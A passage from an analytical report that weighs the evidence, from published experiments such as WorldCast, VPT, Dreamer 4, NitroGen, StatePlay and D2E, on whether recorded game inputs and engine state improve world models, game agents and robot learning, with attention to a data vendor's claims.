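*WorldCast* is the most developed model trained on these datasets. Ye and colleagues trained it on 303 matches from *OpenCS2*, played on four maps, and it lets several people play in one generated world. Each player has a separate computer that generates only that player's view. The computers exchange the players' positions so that each computer can draw the other players in the right place. They also exchange some earlier frames to keep the scenery consistent.

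The recorded positions are essential to the training. Once the model is running, no game engine exists to report where anyone is, so each computer has to estimate its player's position from the video it has just generated. It makes two estimates and averages them:

new position = ½ (old position + estimated movement) + ½ (position recognised from the view)

Suppose the movement estimate is always 10 centimetres too long. Over 100 steps, the error would add up to 10 metres. With the averaging and a correctly recognised position, the error after each step is half the previous error plus 5 centimetres, so it levels off at 10 centimetres. Ye and colleagues trained both estimates on the positions in the dataset.

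In ten-second tests, *WorldCast* drew 82% of the visible players in the right place. Two rival designs, which Ye and colleagues retrained on the same data, got 6% and 7%. All three received the true positions, so the gap reflects how well each design used them and doesn't measure the benefit of having them. A faster version of the model scored 90% with true positions and 83% with its own estimates. It generated more than 16 frames per second for each of up to 16 players, using one data-centre graphics processor per player.

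Image quality also stayed nearly constant for an hour, but the players' versions of the world drifted apart. When the model started from the first frames of five teammates and generated the rest, a measure of how well their overlapping views matched fell by about half after the first 30 seconds. Ye and colleagues name the growing error in position as the main limitation.

The *CS2 Match-Level Hierarchical World Model* is closer to what Worldmodeldata recommends in its position paper, since it combines Counter-Strike data with a JEPA. It uses Meta's V-JEPA 2 unchanged and adds a small model trained on Reka's data to predict V-JEPA 2's representations. The prediction error one second ahead was 0.44, compared with 0.77 for assuming that nothing changes. The model learned much less about actions. *CS2 Match-Level Hierarchical World Model (scale300)* tested this by shuffling the action input and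 found that knowing the action accounted for 24% of the model's advantage half a second ahead, 3% at four seconds and about zero at 30 seconds.

Some of that decline occurs because the model predicts 30 seconds ahead in a single step and has no input for the actions a player will take in the meantime. Going from 100 matches to 300 improved the predictions by only about 2%, a more awkward result for a company that sells data by volume. However, the model has just 12 million parameters, and a larger one might have made better use of the additional matches.

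Smaller projects have produced demonstrations with little data. Byrne trained a model on three matches from RekaCS2-10k with one consumer graphics card. The model responds to the keyboard and mouse, but its video is blurry and becomes incoherent after several frames, and Byrne could not confirm that pressing forward moves the view forward. *World-in-Context* (2026) describes a model trained on part of a single map from the Esports World Model Dataset. In the published examples, its controls for firing, crouching and walking also work on maps it had never seen and on realistic images. These examples are pictures, and no success rate was measured for them.

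The closest published test of privately supplied Counter-Strike 2 data had a mixed result. *Kuration SDK* (2026) used 8,635 recorded episodes from an unnamed data partner to retrain DIAMOND, an earlier world model trained on about 95 hours of CS:GO. On Counter-Strike 2 footage, the new version scored 20.9% better than the original on a standard measure of image similarity, which is unsurprising because the original had never been trained on the newer game. But the new version was worse when people tried to play inside it, responding less well to the controls and having more trouble with solid walls. The paper used the episodes without selecting or filtering them, which may partly explain the worse play.

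None of these projects came close to using all the free data. If each of the 303 matches behind *WorldCast* is one map, its training data totals roughly 1,100 player-hours. Khora, a model described in *Population-Scalable Multi-Agent World Modeling across Scene Geometries* (2026), used about 400 hours of CS:GO on one map. A large AI lab could train on far more, but published research on Counter-Strike has so far had enough hours of gameplay.

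### What a paid supplier could add

The most obvious thing a supplier could add for a commercial buyer is permission to use the data, since two of the four datasets have non-commercial licences and the rights to the underlying matches are a separate matter. The next would be more games. Some other games save replays, as Ma and colleagues' Dota 2 and StarCraft II recordings show, but many don't. NitroGen's dataset covers a variety of games but lacks the engine data. A supplier that could get both the inputs and the game state from even 50 varied titles would offer something none of these projects does.

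It could also record different players. Professionals rarely get lost or walk into walls, and a model needs examples of both. PureSkill.gg's *Competitive CS2 Gameplay* dataset covers ordinary matchmaking and is free, but it contains no video, its licence is non-commercial and access requires approval. Private suppliers already offer recordings of players of varying skill. *LeCuration* (2026) describes a small world model trained on such recordings of CS:GO, supplied by another anonymous partner.

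Custom scenarios are the hardest part of the company's offer to reproduce from replays. A replay can't show what would have happened if FalleN had waited instead of firing. With a running game, a supplier could start from the same position many times and try a different action each time, which would give a planner the comparison it has to make. Developers could also generate such data themselves where a game allows it. Ma and colleagues list a Rocket League dataset, made for a model called MIRA, of 10,000 hours of matches between bots, with exact inputs and four synchronised views. Bots don't play like people, so the company's best case is probably a combination of human play to supply realistic situations and a live game to test the alternatives.

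## Experiments on what action labels and game state add

Worldmodeldata's pitch rests on the claims that recorded actions are better training data than inferred ones and that a model learns more from game state than from pixels alone. Researchers have tested parts of both claims on other data. The results suggest that a world model needs far fewer hours of labelled data than the company plans to collect. The evidence for game state is more encouraging, though the benefit depends heavily on how developers build the model.

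Many of the experiments on labels train an agent, a model that plays the game, instead of a world model. The usual method is behavior cloning, in which the agent learns to imitate recorded players:

p(action | past observations)

An agent has to output the action, which a world model receives as an input. This difference matters to a data buyer because behavior cloning can't use video until someone supplies the actions, while a world model can learn a lot about how scenes change from unlabeled video.

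### How OpenAI made inferred labels work

The large-scale use of inferred labels goes back to OpenAI's Minecraft dataset. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained their inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of contractors' recorded play. On recordings held back from training, it got 90.6% of key presses right and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement. The model then labelled 70,000 hours of web video, which Baker and colleagues had filtered from 270,000 hours.

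The earlier example of the T-junction gives an idea of what such errors could cost. If an inverse dynamics model confused left and right 9.4% of the time, the uncertainty left after reading its label would be

−0.094 log₂ 0.094 − 0.906 log₂ 0.906 ≈ 0.45 bits,

so the label would remove only a little over half of the original bit. The true cost is probably much lower. A turn lasts many frames and swings the whole view, so a model will rarely get it wrong. Its errors are more likely to fall on brief presses.

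The inverse dynamics model also needed little recorded play. Baker and colleagues trained versions of it on different amounts, used each version to label the same web videos, and trained an agent on each set of labels. The agents could craft items once the labelling model had been trained on at least 10 hours of recordings, and they improved quickly up to 100 hours, with little or no gain beyond that.

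Baker and colleagues acknowledged that their method would be unimportant if they could cheaply record as much play as they had found on the web, but they estimated that this would cost millions of dollars. Worldmodeldata is betting that it can get the recordings for much less. Baker and colleagues' method needs only a small amount of recorded play, whose cost they put at about $2,000. If that figure covers the 100 hours, the price was $20 an hour, and a million hours would cost $20 million, about twice Worldmodeldata's seed round. They also estimated that more than a million hours of Minecraft video were available online, so for this one game, free video could match the company's planned library in hours.

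The agents benefited from the extra hours of video. Those trained on 1,000 hours or less learned from recorded labels, and those trained on 5,000 hours or more learned from inferred ones. Only agents with more than 5,000 hours began to build crafting tables, which players need for most later items. After further training on recordings of people building houses, only the agent with the full 70,000 hours made stone tools. Inferred labels were good enough to make a large stock of video useful. But the type of label changed with the number of hours, so the experiment can't show how much better the agents would have been with 70,000 hours of recorded labels.

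### A result that favours recorded labels

Baker and colleagues concluded that recorded play was far more useful for training an inverse dynamics model than for training an agent directly. Three years later, researchers at Google DeepMind got better results by training several Minecraft agents directly on OpenAI's contractor recordings, about 2,500 hours in total (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). Even their simple behavior-cloning agent, which used only the relevant parts of the recordings, outperformed OpenAI's best agent trained on inferred labels. OpenAI's agent made sticks in 53% of hour-long episodes and rarely got further.

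Hafner and colleagues say their main agent used 100 times less data than OpenAI's. That ratio is based on the 270,000 hours of web video that OpenAI started with. OpenAI trained its main model on the 70,000 hours left after filtering, so the ratio is closer to 28.

This is the best published result for recorded labels, but the two agents differed in more than their labels. The newer agent had a more modern design and learned to predict several actions ahead. Its recordings came from people OpenAI had paid to play, while the web videos came from anyone who had uploaded Minecraft footage. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. Still, the result shows that a few thousand hours of good recordings can be more useful than tens of thousands of hours of web video with inferred labels, at least for an agent that plays one game.

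### Reading a controller off the screen

NVIDIA's NitroGen project got its labels a third way, from the controller displays that some players add to their videos. These displays come from the player's real inputs, so they can show presses that had no effect in the game. The labels are therefore recorded inputs, but software has to read them back from compressed video.

*NitroGen* describes three steps for labeling players' actions in video. First, software searches 25 frames of each video for an on-screen controller by comparing them with about 300 templates. A model then examines pairs of consecutive frames, locates each joystick's position on an 11-by-11 grid, and identifies which buttons are pressed. The researchers trained this model on 8 million artificial frames, made by drawing controllers with random inputs over game footage, so they knew the correct inputs for each frame. Finally,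 they kept only the segments in which the player was doing something at least half the time, which reduced 71,000 hours of video to 40,000. They also masked the controller in the remaining video so that an agent could not learn to read the inputs from it.

To check the labels, the researchers recorded play from six games along with the true inputs. The software's button accuracy averaged 96% per frame and ranged from 91% to 98% across types of controller. For joysticks, the average R² was 0.84, where 1 means a perfect match, and ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. The button figure may overstate how well the software detects presses, because most buttons are up most of the time. If the score averages over all the buttons, software that always answered "not pressed" would also do well. The joystick result is a more demanding test, and a supplier of exact recordings could improve on it meaningfully.

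The check also doesn't fully capture errors caused by the controller display lagging slightly behind the player's input, or by players assigning different functions to the same button. The filter makes the data less useful for world models because it removes long stretches in which the player does nothing. Those stretches are of little use to an agent, but they show which changes in a game happen without the player.

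The project's best-known number, a relative improvement of "up to 52%", has been in the *NitroGen* paper since it first appeared in December 2025. It measures the benefit of pretraining, which means training on broad data before training on the target task. The researchers left one game out of the pretraining data and then trained the agent on a limited amount of play from that game. They compared it with an identical agent that had the same data from that game and the same computing budget, but no pretraining.

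| New game | Hours from that game | Tasks | Completed with pretraining | Completed without | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D action role-playing game | 30 | Combat | 73.3% | 48.3% | 52% |
| 3D action role-playing game | 30 | Navigation | 60.0% | 48.0% | 25% |
| 3D action role-playing game | 30 | Specific to the game | 66.6% | 63.3% | 5% |
| Roguelike seen from above | 60 | Average | 53.0% | 48.1% | 10% |
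| Roguelike seen from above | 120 | Average | 65.6% | 57.8% | 13% |
| Roguelike seen from above | 240 | Average | 81.0% | 76.0% | 7% |

The 52% gain is the best of these results and equals 25 percentage points. It shows that experience of many games can help an agent in a new one, particularly with skills that games share. Action role-playing games make up 35% of the pretraining hours, which probably helped in the first game. The comparison doesn't test the value of recorded labels, since no agent was trained on a version of the 40,000 hours that had them.

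One of the games was a roguelike, a type of game that usually has randomly generated levels. An agent trained on 120 hours of data from that game with no pretraining completed more tasks than one trained on 60 hours with the full pretraining. The extra 60 hours from the roguelike therefore helped more than 40,000 hours from other games. If this holds more widely, a customer that cares about one game or one type of scene should buy a small, targeted dataset before a large, general one.

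### What more recorded play bought

The largest open experiment with recorded inputs from many games is the one in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, published in January 2026. From its collection of more than 8,300 hours, the researchers took a fixed set of about 7,000 hours. They then trained agents of four sizes on 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and 100% of it. The test loss, a measure of how badly an agent predicts a player's next key presses, fell smoothly as the data grew:

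L(D) = L∞ + (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of training frames, L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. For the largest agent, L∞ is 1.111, D_c is 17 and α is 0.2336. Each doubling of the data therefore cuts the loss above L∞ by about 15% (2^−0.2336 ≈ 0.85).

Extending the curve to a million hours gives a rough estimate of what Worldmodeldata's library could do for this type of agent. The avoidable loss would fall by about 69% compared with 7,000 hours, but it was already small, so the total loss given by the formula would only fall from about 1.129 to 1.117. Even a small change could matter, because players hold keys down for many frames, which makes most frames easy to predict. The difficult moments, when the player does something new, have little effect on the average. The estimate is rough because a million hours is about 140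 times the amount of data behind the curve.

More training data also made the agents rely more on the screen. A common fault in behavior cloning is that an agent learns to repeat the previous key press because that is usually right, just as a driving agent can learn to brake because its brake lights are already on. The researchers measured reliance on the screen by replacing about half of the frames in a sequence with frames from other scenes in the same game, leaving the earlier actions unchanged, and checking how much the agent's output changed. The output generally changed more in agents trained on more data, except at the smallest amount, about 420 hours.

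These results measure prediction, though, and the researchers tested play only with agents trained on the full set. Another experiment in the same paper shows that better prediction doesn't guarantee better play. The researchers trained an inverse dynamics model on their recordings and used it to label a collection of web video about ten times larger. They pretrained an agent on the inferred labels, then trained it on all the recorded play. Its test loss was substantially lower than that of a same-sized agent trained only on recorded play.

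It played about as well as the other agent. It completed a lap of a simple racing game in 38 seconds, compared with 38.1. In a simple shooting game it scored 24 points, compared with 26.5, a difference well within the variation between runs. People who watched both agents play commercial games had no significant preference. The researchers suspect that the web video included too much unrelated play, which taught the agent odd movements.

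This experiment comes closest to directly testing the company's first claim. It suggests that inferred labels add little once a developer has thousands of hours of recorded play. But the web video was also less relevant than the recordings, and the researchers didn't try adding 80,000 more hours of recorded play instead, which might also have helped little.

### A world model needs few labels

The case for a million labelled hours looks even weaker for world models. Hafner and colleagues tested how much labelled video the world model in their Dreamer 4 agent needs to learn the effects of actions. They trained every version of the model on the same 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but supplied the matching actions for 0, 10, 100, 1,000 or all of those hours. They used a placeholder where the actions were missing.

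They then showed each version 320 frames of new play, gave it the player's next 16 actions, and compared the video it generated with what really happened. They used two standard measures. PSNR compares the pictures pixel by pixel, while SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. They put each score on a scale between the version with no actions and the version with all of them:

relative score = (score − score with no actions) / (score with all actions − score with no actions)

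With 10 hours of actions, the model reached 53% on PSNR and 75% on SSIM. With 100 hours, or 4% of the data, it reached 85% and 100%, so the next 2,400 hours of labels added little measurable benefit. Hafner and colleagues took the labelled hours in order, which made the test slightly harder because those hours covered fewer players and worlds than a random selection would have.

The model could also apply what it had learned about actions to places for which it had no action labels. Minecraft has a main world, the Overworld, and two other dimensions that look very different. Hafner and colleagues supplied actions only for the Overworld and tested the model in the other two dimensions, where it reached 76% on PSNR and 80% on SSIM. It still needed video of those dimensions, and in an earlier experiment without any, it did poorly in one of them. A wide range of video seems to matter much more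 here than a large number of labels.

This result weakens the case for Worldmodeldata's target of a million labelled hours. If 100 hours per game is enough, a library of 500 games would need 50,000 labelled hours, or 5% of the target. Developers could use unlabelled video for the rest. Games that share controls and physics might need fewer than 100 labelled hours each.

The test covers only sixteen frames, or 0.8 seconds at Minecraft's 20 frames per second, so it can't detect whether the model correctly predicts consequences that take longer to appear. Its score is also an average over ordinary play. If players use a certain item once every ten hours, 100 hours contain about ten examples and 2,541 hours contain about 250. A model that handled the item badly would score almost as well, but its errors would affect a planner that had to use the item. The labelled and unlabelled video also came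 from the same set of contractors. Web video is more varied and cluttered, so a model may need more labels to learn from it.

Dreamer 4's world model was trained on 2,541 hours of gameplay with every action included, and it is a good simulator of only one game. A person playing inside it completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall and rowing a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. The dataset was small, but Hafner and colleagues used a large model and hundreds of specialised chips.

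### Instrumenting a game for its state

The company's second claim, about game state, has stronger support, though the first large experiment had mixed results. For *WildWorld*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) modified the game Monster Hunter Wilds to record data from its engine. At each tick, their tools saved the characters' and monsters' positions, speeds, health, current animations and skeletons (the positions of their joints), along with the picture and a matching depth image. The dataset has 108 million frames, or 1,000 hours at 30 frames per second, with 119 columns of data per frame.

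This dataset is close to the product that Worldmodeldata describes, but an important difference is that no people played the game. Li and colleagues let the game's own computer-controlled companions fight the monsters, so the dataset has no human key presses. The "actions" are the engine's 455 codes for the animation that a character is performing.

Li and colleagues trained four versions of existing video generators on this data. Each version continues a scene from its first frame, and they differ in the extra information they receive. In the table, "action following" is the share of segments in which an AI judge found that the character performed the right action. "State alignment" measures how closely the joints of the characters and monsters follow their true paths.

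| Extra information | Action following | State alignment | Error in camera path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no training on the game | 53.8% | 11.3% | 4.63 |
| Camera path | 83.5% | 15.2% | 2.02 |
| Video of the true skeletons | 92.8% | 22.0% | 2.55 |
| Camera path and true state in every frame | 85.7% | 16.1% | 0.94 |
| Camera path and true state in the first frame only | 74.7% | 16.1% | 1.01 |

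Two versions of the model received the game state as well as the camera path. The one that received the true state for every frame scored only 2.2 percentage points higher on action following than the version that received the camera path alone. That is a small gain, given that the true state included where every monster would be. The test used 200 samples, and the AI judge agreed with people 85% of the time, so the difference may partly be noise.

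A working world model has to predict the future state itself. The last version did this, starting from the true state of the first frame, and scored almost 9 points lower on action following than the version with no state. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that build up as each prediction becomes the basis for the next. The state still roughly halved the error in the camera path, even when the model had to predict the state, and it slightly improved the alignment of the characters. The alignment scores are all low partly because the tracking software is imperfect, scoring only 43% on real footage from the game.

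The skeleton results show that the choice of data matters as much as the amount. Skeletons improved both action following and alignment more than the rest of the game state did, probably because they specify how a body moves in a form a video generator can easily use. A customer might get more from a few well-chosen columns than from all 200 that Worldmodeldata advertises.

### A model that learned the rules of a fighting game

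A smaller experiment produced a much clearer benefit. *StatePlay* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a world model on Street Fighter 3, a game in which two characters fight until one runs out of health. Each character also has a meter that must fill before they can perform a special attack. Existing world models often break these rules, for example by letting a character fight on with no health.

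Lin and colleagues recorded 10,000 five-second clips, or about 14 hours. For every clip they read five numbers from the game's memory: the timer, both characters' health and both characters' meters. Their model predicts these numbers and the video together, using each to help predict the other. They compared it with several world models that they trained on the same clips without the five numbers.

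Two AI judges checked 100 generated clips for events such as the right character winning. According to the first judge, StatePlay followed the rules in 82.3% of clips, compared with 63.7% for the best model without state. The second judge gave lower scores, 78.3% and 59.7%, but the gap was the same, 18.6 percentage points. StatePlay was slightly less accurate at carrying out the player's moves and attacks.

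However, the gain depended on how the model used the state data. Lin and colleagues also built versions of StatePlay that used the same data in other ways. When the state and the video shared one network, the first judge's score fell to 64.7%, about the same as the best model without any state. When the networks were separate but the state predictions were trained with a method designed for images, it fell to 60.7%. With both changes, it was 52.0%. A company that buys state data will therefore need to work out how to use it, and may see no benefit at first.

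The game also shows all five numbers on screen as bars and a clock. The model without state could have read them there, but it had to learn that a few small coloured bars decide the fight. StatePlay shows that labelling these values helps a model learn the rules. It doesn't test whether engine data helps when the picture leaves something out, such as an opponent behind a wall, which is where that data should be most valuable.

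In *From Offline Trajectories to Online Adaptation*, Campese and Moschitti studied a JEPA with access to game data, a combination in line with Worldmodeldata's position paper. They trained it on recorded play from Pokémon Red, using both the picture and the contents of the game's memory. They then froze it and used its representations as the input for an agent that learned by trial and error. From 48 starting points that were new to it, this agent collected two to eight times as much reward as agents that used a general-purpose vision model, an untrained network, or a JEPA that was still being adjusted while the agent trained.

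It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the game memory. The abstract mentions no version of the JEPA that was given only the picture, so any training on the game might have produced the gain. A more useful finding for a data supplier is that play by a nearly random program was better training data than play by an expert program, when both started from the same varied points in the game. Random play probably reaches more unusual situations. The player skill that Worldmodeldata advertises may therefore be a disadvantage for this purpose.

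All three of these experiments on game state used computer players, which makes sense because a game's rules are the same whoever is playing and a program can play all day at almost no cost. This is a problem for a company that sells recordings of human play, because a developer with access to a game engine can produce state data without human players. Human recordings should matter more for training agents, or for predicting what other people will do.

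Dreamer 4 shows another use for engine data. OpenAI's recordings included a log of events, such as when a player obtained an item. Hafner and colleagues used the log to define 20 tasks and to reward the agent for completing them inside the world model. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes and found diamonds in 0.7%, becoming the first to find diamonds without practising in the real game. The researchers didn't test how well it would have done without the log, but someone would have had to identify those events from the video. An event log is far smaller than a full record of the game state.

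### Footage without menus

A supplier with access to the engine can also switch off the health bars, maps and menus that cover part of the screen. Shen, Jin and Chen (2026) tested whether removing these overlays improves training in *GAME2WORLD Engine*. They took 5,442 clips without overlays, made a copy of each with artificial menus added, and trained the same small video generator on each set. Because the underlying footage was identical, this is one of the better-controlled comparisons in the field.

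The paper reports that removing the menus improved the overall quality score by 6.83%, but this figure doesn't match its published scores. The overall score rose by 0.077, from −0.009 to 0.068, and percentages mean very little on a scale that runs through zero. Most of the improvement was in motion quality, which rose from −0.367 to −0.298. The score for how well the videos matched their descriptions fell very slightly. Clean footage therefore seems to help, but by an amount that is hard to interpret. The generator took only text as input, so the experiment doesn't show whether clean footage helps a model respond to actions.

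Removing the menus also has a drawback, because they often contain the only visible record of a player's health or ammunition. A world model trained on clean footage therefore can't predict when a character is about to run out of either. The natural solution is to provide those values as separate data, which a supplier with access to the game engine can do.

Developers who use web video may eventually be able to remove the menus from it, but for now footage recorded without menus is better. Shen and colleagues also trained a model that erases menus and fills in the scene behind them. It scored 95 out of 100 on artificial menus and 80 on real gameplay videos, but its score on the real videos fell to 52 without a clean reference image.

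Less visible differences in recording can matter too. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, agents behaved differently in the live game than on compressed recordings of it, partly because the training software and the live software shrank the picture using different methods. The results looked identical to a person. A buyer should ask a supplier exactly how it compressed and resized its video.

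### The comparison that is still missing

Nobody has compared recorded action labels with inferred ones on the same hours of the same video. OpenAI's experiments and the later ones that favoured recorded play changed both the type of label and the number of hours. The experiments on game state held the footage more constant, but two of them relied on AI judges and each covered a single game. Almost all of the tests measured success inside games, which leaves open whether the same data would help a robot or a car. None of the tests used Worldmodeldata's data.

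The missing test would be fairly simple to run. A researcher could take 1,000 hours of play with recorded inputs, train an inverse dynamics model on 100 of them, and use it to label the other 900. They could then train the same world model on those 900 hours three times, once with no labels, once with inferred labels and once with recorded labels. A fourth version could add the game state. The test should include rare actions and predictions several seconds ahead, where recorded labels are most likely to make a difference.

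The public Counter-Strike datasets already contain enough play for this test, so Worldmodeldata's competitors and customers could run it without buying anything. Worldmodeldata has the most to gain from running it first. If recorded labels performed clearly better, it could show buyers the measured gain. Otherwise, it could put more of its seed money into game state and a wider range of games before paying for a million hours of key presses.

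## Experiments on carrying learning from games to robots and cars

Worldmodeldata hopes its customers will include makers of robots and self-driving cars, who need data that improves a machine's performance outside the game, an effect researchers call transfer. Several groups have tested transfer on robots and found gains, though mostly in simulation. The two main tests on real robots included only 270 attempts at a task in total. Apparently nobody has yet compared game data with the same amount of ordinary video, which developers can collect from the web.

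### What makes a test of transfer fair

A fair test trains the same model with and without game data. Both versions then receive the same robot data, train on it for the same time, and attempt the same physical task or an accepted simulated benchmark. The effect of the game data is

gain = success rate with game data − success rate without it.

The version with game data has also had more training, which may help whatever the data contains. To control for this, researchers need another version that gets the same amount of extra training on different data. Ordinary video is the natural choice, since a customer that didn't buy game recordings would probably use it instead.

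Customers also pay to collect fewer expensive robot recordings, and success rates alone don't measure that reduction. *Hand-Object Interaction in the Age of Large Foundation Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge pretraining on human video by how much robot data it saves and by how well the skills transfer to tasks, objects and robot bodies absent from training. Both measures also suit pretraining on game data.

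Robot trials are slow, so researchers often run few of them. With n attempts per version and success rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the gain is roughly

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

A gain smaller than about twice this figure could easily be luck.

### Desktop games and a robot arm

In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) came close to this test with recordings of ordinary computer games. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play across 31 games in a month, and the researchers trained on 259 hours of human play. They also built an inverse dynamics model and used it to label another 1,055 hours of YouTube gameplay.

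The researchers started from a model with one billion parameters that handles images and text but had no robot training. They trained one version directly on the robot data. The others first learned to predict players' keyboard and mouse inputs, either from the human recordings alone or from the recordings and YouTube videos together. The table gives success rates.

| Test | Setting | No game data | 259 hours, recorded labels | About 1,300 hours, mostly inferred labels |
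|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, all tasks | Simulated robot arm | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| LIBERO, long tasks only | Simulated robot arm | 54.2% | 93.6% | 87.2% |
| Meta-World | Simulated robot arm | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| CANVAS | Simulated navigation | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Putting a cube in a box | Real SO101 arm | 70% | 80% | 80% |

LIBERO is a widely used benchmark in which a simulated arm moves household objects. The long tasks, one of its four groups of tasks, accounted for more than four-fifths of the overall gain from the recorded play. Scores on the other three groups rose by 1.4 to 5 points.

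Choi and colleagues suggest that a model learns from games how to plan a sequence of actions, which would fit this pattern. But they found that the model trained without game data learned almost nothing at the start of its robot training, while the game-trained versions improved immediately. Longer robot training might therefore have closed some of the gap.

The result on the real arm is weak evidence of a gain. Each version made 30 attempts, so the scores of 70% and 80% mean 21 and 24 successes. The standard error of the difference is about 11 points, larger than the 10-point gain. Detecting a gain of that size reliably would have taken about 290 attempts per version, or roughly ten hours of robot time per version at two minutes an attempt. A company considering a large data purchase could easily run a test of that length.

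*D2E* is more encouraging for a seller of recorded inputs. Its inverse dynamics model got between 61% and 86% of key presses right, even in six games that were in its training data. Adding YouTube videos labelled by that model lowered the score on LIBERO, a robot manipulation benchmark, by 4.4 points. Choi and colleagues think that manipulation depends more on precise human input than on the amount of data. In navigation, only the version with the YouTube videos improved. But adding those videos changed the number of hours and the mix of games as well as the labels, so neither result isolates the effect of label quality.

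### The same recordings in a stronger robot model

In November 2026, Shan, Jin and colleagues at a Beijing company published a larger test, *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, which used 223 hours of the *D2E* recordings. They started with InternVLA-A1.5, a model designed to control robots. They trained it to predict a player's next keyboard and mouse inputs, and to guide a separate video model in predicting the next second of footage. The video model stayed fixed, so any improvement in its predictions had to come from what the robot model had learned about the game.

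Shan and colleagues then trained the game version and the original separately on each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. The original succeeded in 1,718 of 2,000 attempts (85.90%) and the game version in 1,811 (90.55%). If the attempts are independent, this 4.65-point gain has a standard error of about one point, so chance variation between attempts is unlikely to explain it.

Luck in training is harder to rule out, because the researchers trained each version only once per group of tasks. The game stage also added about 1.6 million training samples, compared with 640,000 in the robot training for each group, and no other version received the same amount of additional training on different data. Shan and colleagues say their comparison can't separate the effect of game data from that of extra training.

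The pattern of gains is also hard to reconcile with *D2E*, which used the same source of game data and the same benchmark:

| LIBERO tasks | Gain in *D2E*, recorded play only | Gain in Shan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial (different arrangements) | 1.4 points | 9.2 points |
| Object (different objects) | 1.4 points | 6.8 points |
| Goal (different goals) | 5.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Long (several steps) | 39.4 points | 2.4 points |

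If games mainly taught planning, the long tasks should have improved most in both models. The game data may instead help wherever the original model is weak. Without game data, the *D2E* model completed only 54% of long tasks, while InternVLA-A1.5 completed 80%. This doesn't fully explain the results, because long tasks were still InternVLA-A1.5's weakest group.

The average also combines large gains and large losses on individual tasks. Of the 40 tasks, 24 improved, 10 got worse and six stayed the same. The game version put two mugs on their plates in 30 of 50 attempts, up from 14, but put soup and tomato sauce in a basket in only 24 of 50, down from 42. A better average therefore doesn't guarantee better results on a particular job, so a factory that needs a robot for one job has good reason to test it on that job before buying.

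### A cooking game built for robots

The best evidence from a real robot comes from a game that researchers designed for the purpose. For *From Gameplay to Policy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a virtual-reality cooking game that people play with their bare hands while wearing a consumer headset. The game records the positions of 26 joints in each hand, the positions of objects, and when the player grasps or releases them.

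The researchers extract from this data where the hand touches an object and where it should move next. A small model learns to predict both from a single picture, and the robot's control model uses those predictions as extra input while it learns from a few real demonstrations. Li, Zhu and colleagues don't use the players' movements as commands for the robot, but leave that to future work.

On a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, the control model succeeded in 30 of 60 attempts alone and 41 of 60 with the game-trained predictions. The full system without the game training succeeded in 28, so the improvement probably didn't come from the added components. The gain over the control model alone is 18 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9. That is stronger than the result on the *D2E* arm, though another 60 attempts could change it considerably.

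In the simulated tests, game training helped more when there was less robot data. Compared with the same system without it, game training added an average of 9.9 points with five demonstrations per task and 4.5 points with 50. For two of the three control models, game training plus five demonstrations did about as well as 50 demonstrations alone.

A robotics company would pay for that saving, but Counter-Strike 2 is a poor source of it. The cooking game records hands picking things up, pouring and using tools, while a shooter mostly records people walking, aiming and firing. Worldmodeldata's custom environments could be more useful to makers of robot arms than its library of matches, if the company can build scenarios that involve handling objects in these ways.

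### Ordinary video as the alternative

The main alternative to game data is ordinary video combined with a small amount of robot data. Meta trained the leading example, *V-JEPA 2* (2025), on a million hours of internet video and 62 hours of robot recordings from the public Droid dataset.

*V-JEPA 2* calls the robot recordings unlabelled because nobody had marked the tasks or rewarded the successes. The term could mislead a reader interested in action labels, since the model still learned from the recordings to predict the effects of the arm's actions. It then grasped and moved objects in places where it had never trained, by planning towards sub-goals that the researchers supplied. According to *World Models* (2026), it controlled real Franka arms without training on the specific tasks.

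This experiment provides a baseline for game data, though it didn't test any. If a customer can get a working robot from web video and 62 hours of robot recordings, a seller has to show that game footage produces a better robot or reduces the hours of recordings needed. Comparing a few thousand hours each of web video and game footage might be enough to see a difference.

Game-based training faces tougher competition from more recent systems. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a robot model that started from video, images and audio, with an emphasis on video. In September 2026 the model achieved the highest success rate on RoboLab-120, a public leaderboard for robot control. Generalist's *GEN-1* averages 99% on simple physical tasks where earlier models reached 64%, using one hour of robot data for each result. The idea that a little real data can complete a model's training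 is therefore well supported, but games are only one of several ways to prepare a model for that step.

### General Intuition's walking robot

General Intuition, which trains on Medal's clips, has demonstrated its software on a real robot. i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI to act* describes one model that plays a game on a monitor and steers a large four-legged robot around the company's office. The robot sees through a single camera. The company adapted the model to the robot with eight minutes of real robot data, collected on the street rather than in the office. The robot sometimes clips a chair leg or a bin.

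Eight minutes is very little, which suggests that the model had already learned a good deal about moving through a space. But the demonstration included no comparison with a model that lacked the game training. It is also hard to score, because an exploring robot has no set destination to reach. Collisions per hour, with and without the game clips, would be much more informative. General Intuition has apparently published neither that comparison nor a result on a standard robot benchmark.

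The choice of robot probably helped. Pim de Witte, the chief executive, says the model works on anything a person can control with a game controller or a keyboard and mouse. A four-legged robot of this kind usually has its own software for balancing and placing its feet, so the model only has to choose a direction and speed, as players do with a thumbstick. Normal games have no equivalent to controlling a robot hand with many joints.

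In the Finnish report *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille* (November 2026), ETN says the company has opened its models to a limited group of partners in gaming, simulation and robotics, so outside tests may follow.

### Friction, contact and touch

A game's simplified friction and contact matter most when a machine has to act on the prediction. The distance a car needs to stop is approximately

d = v² / (2μg),

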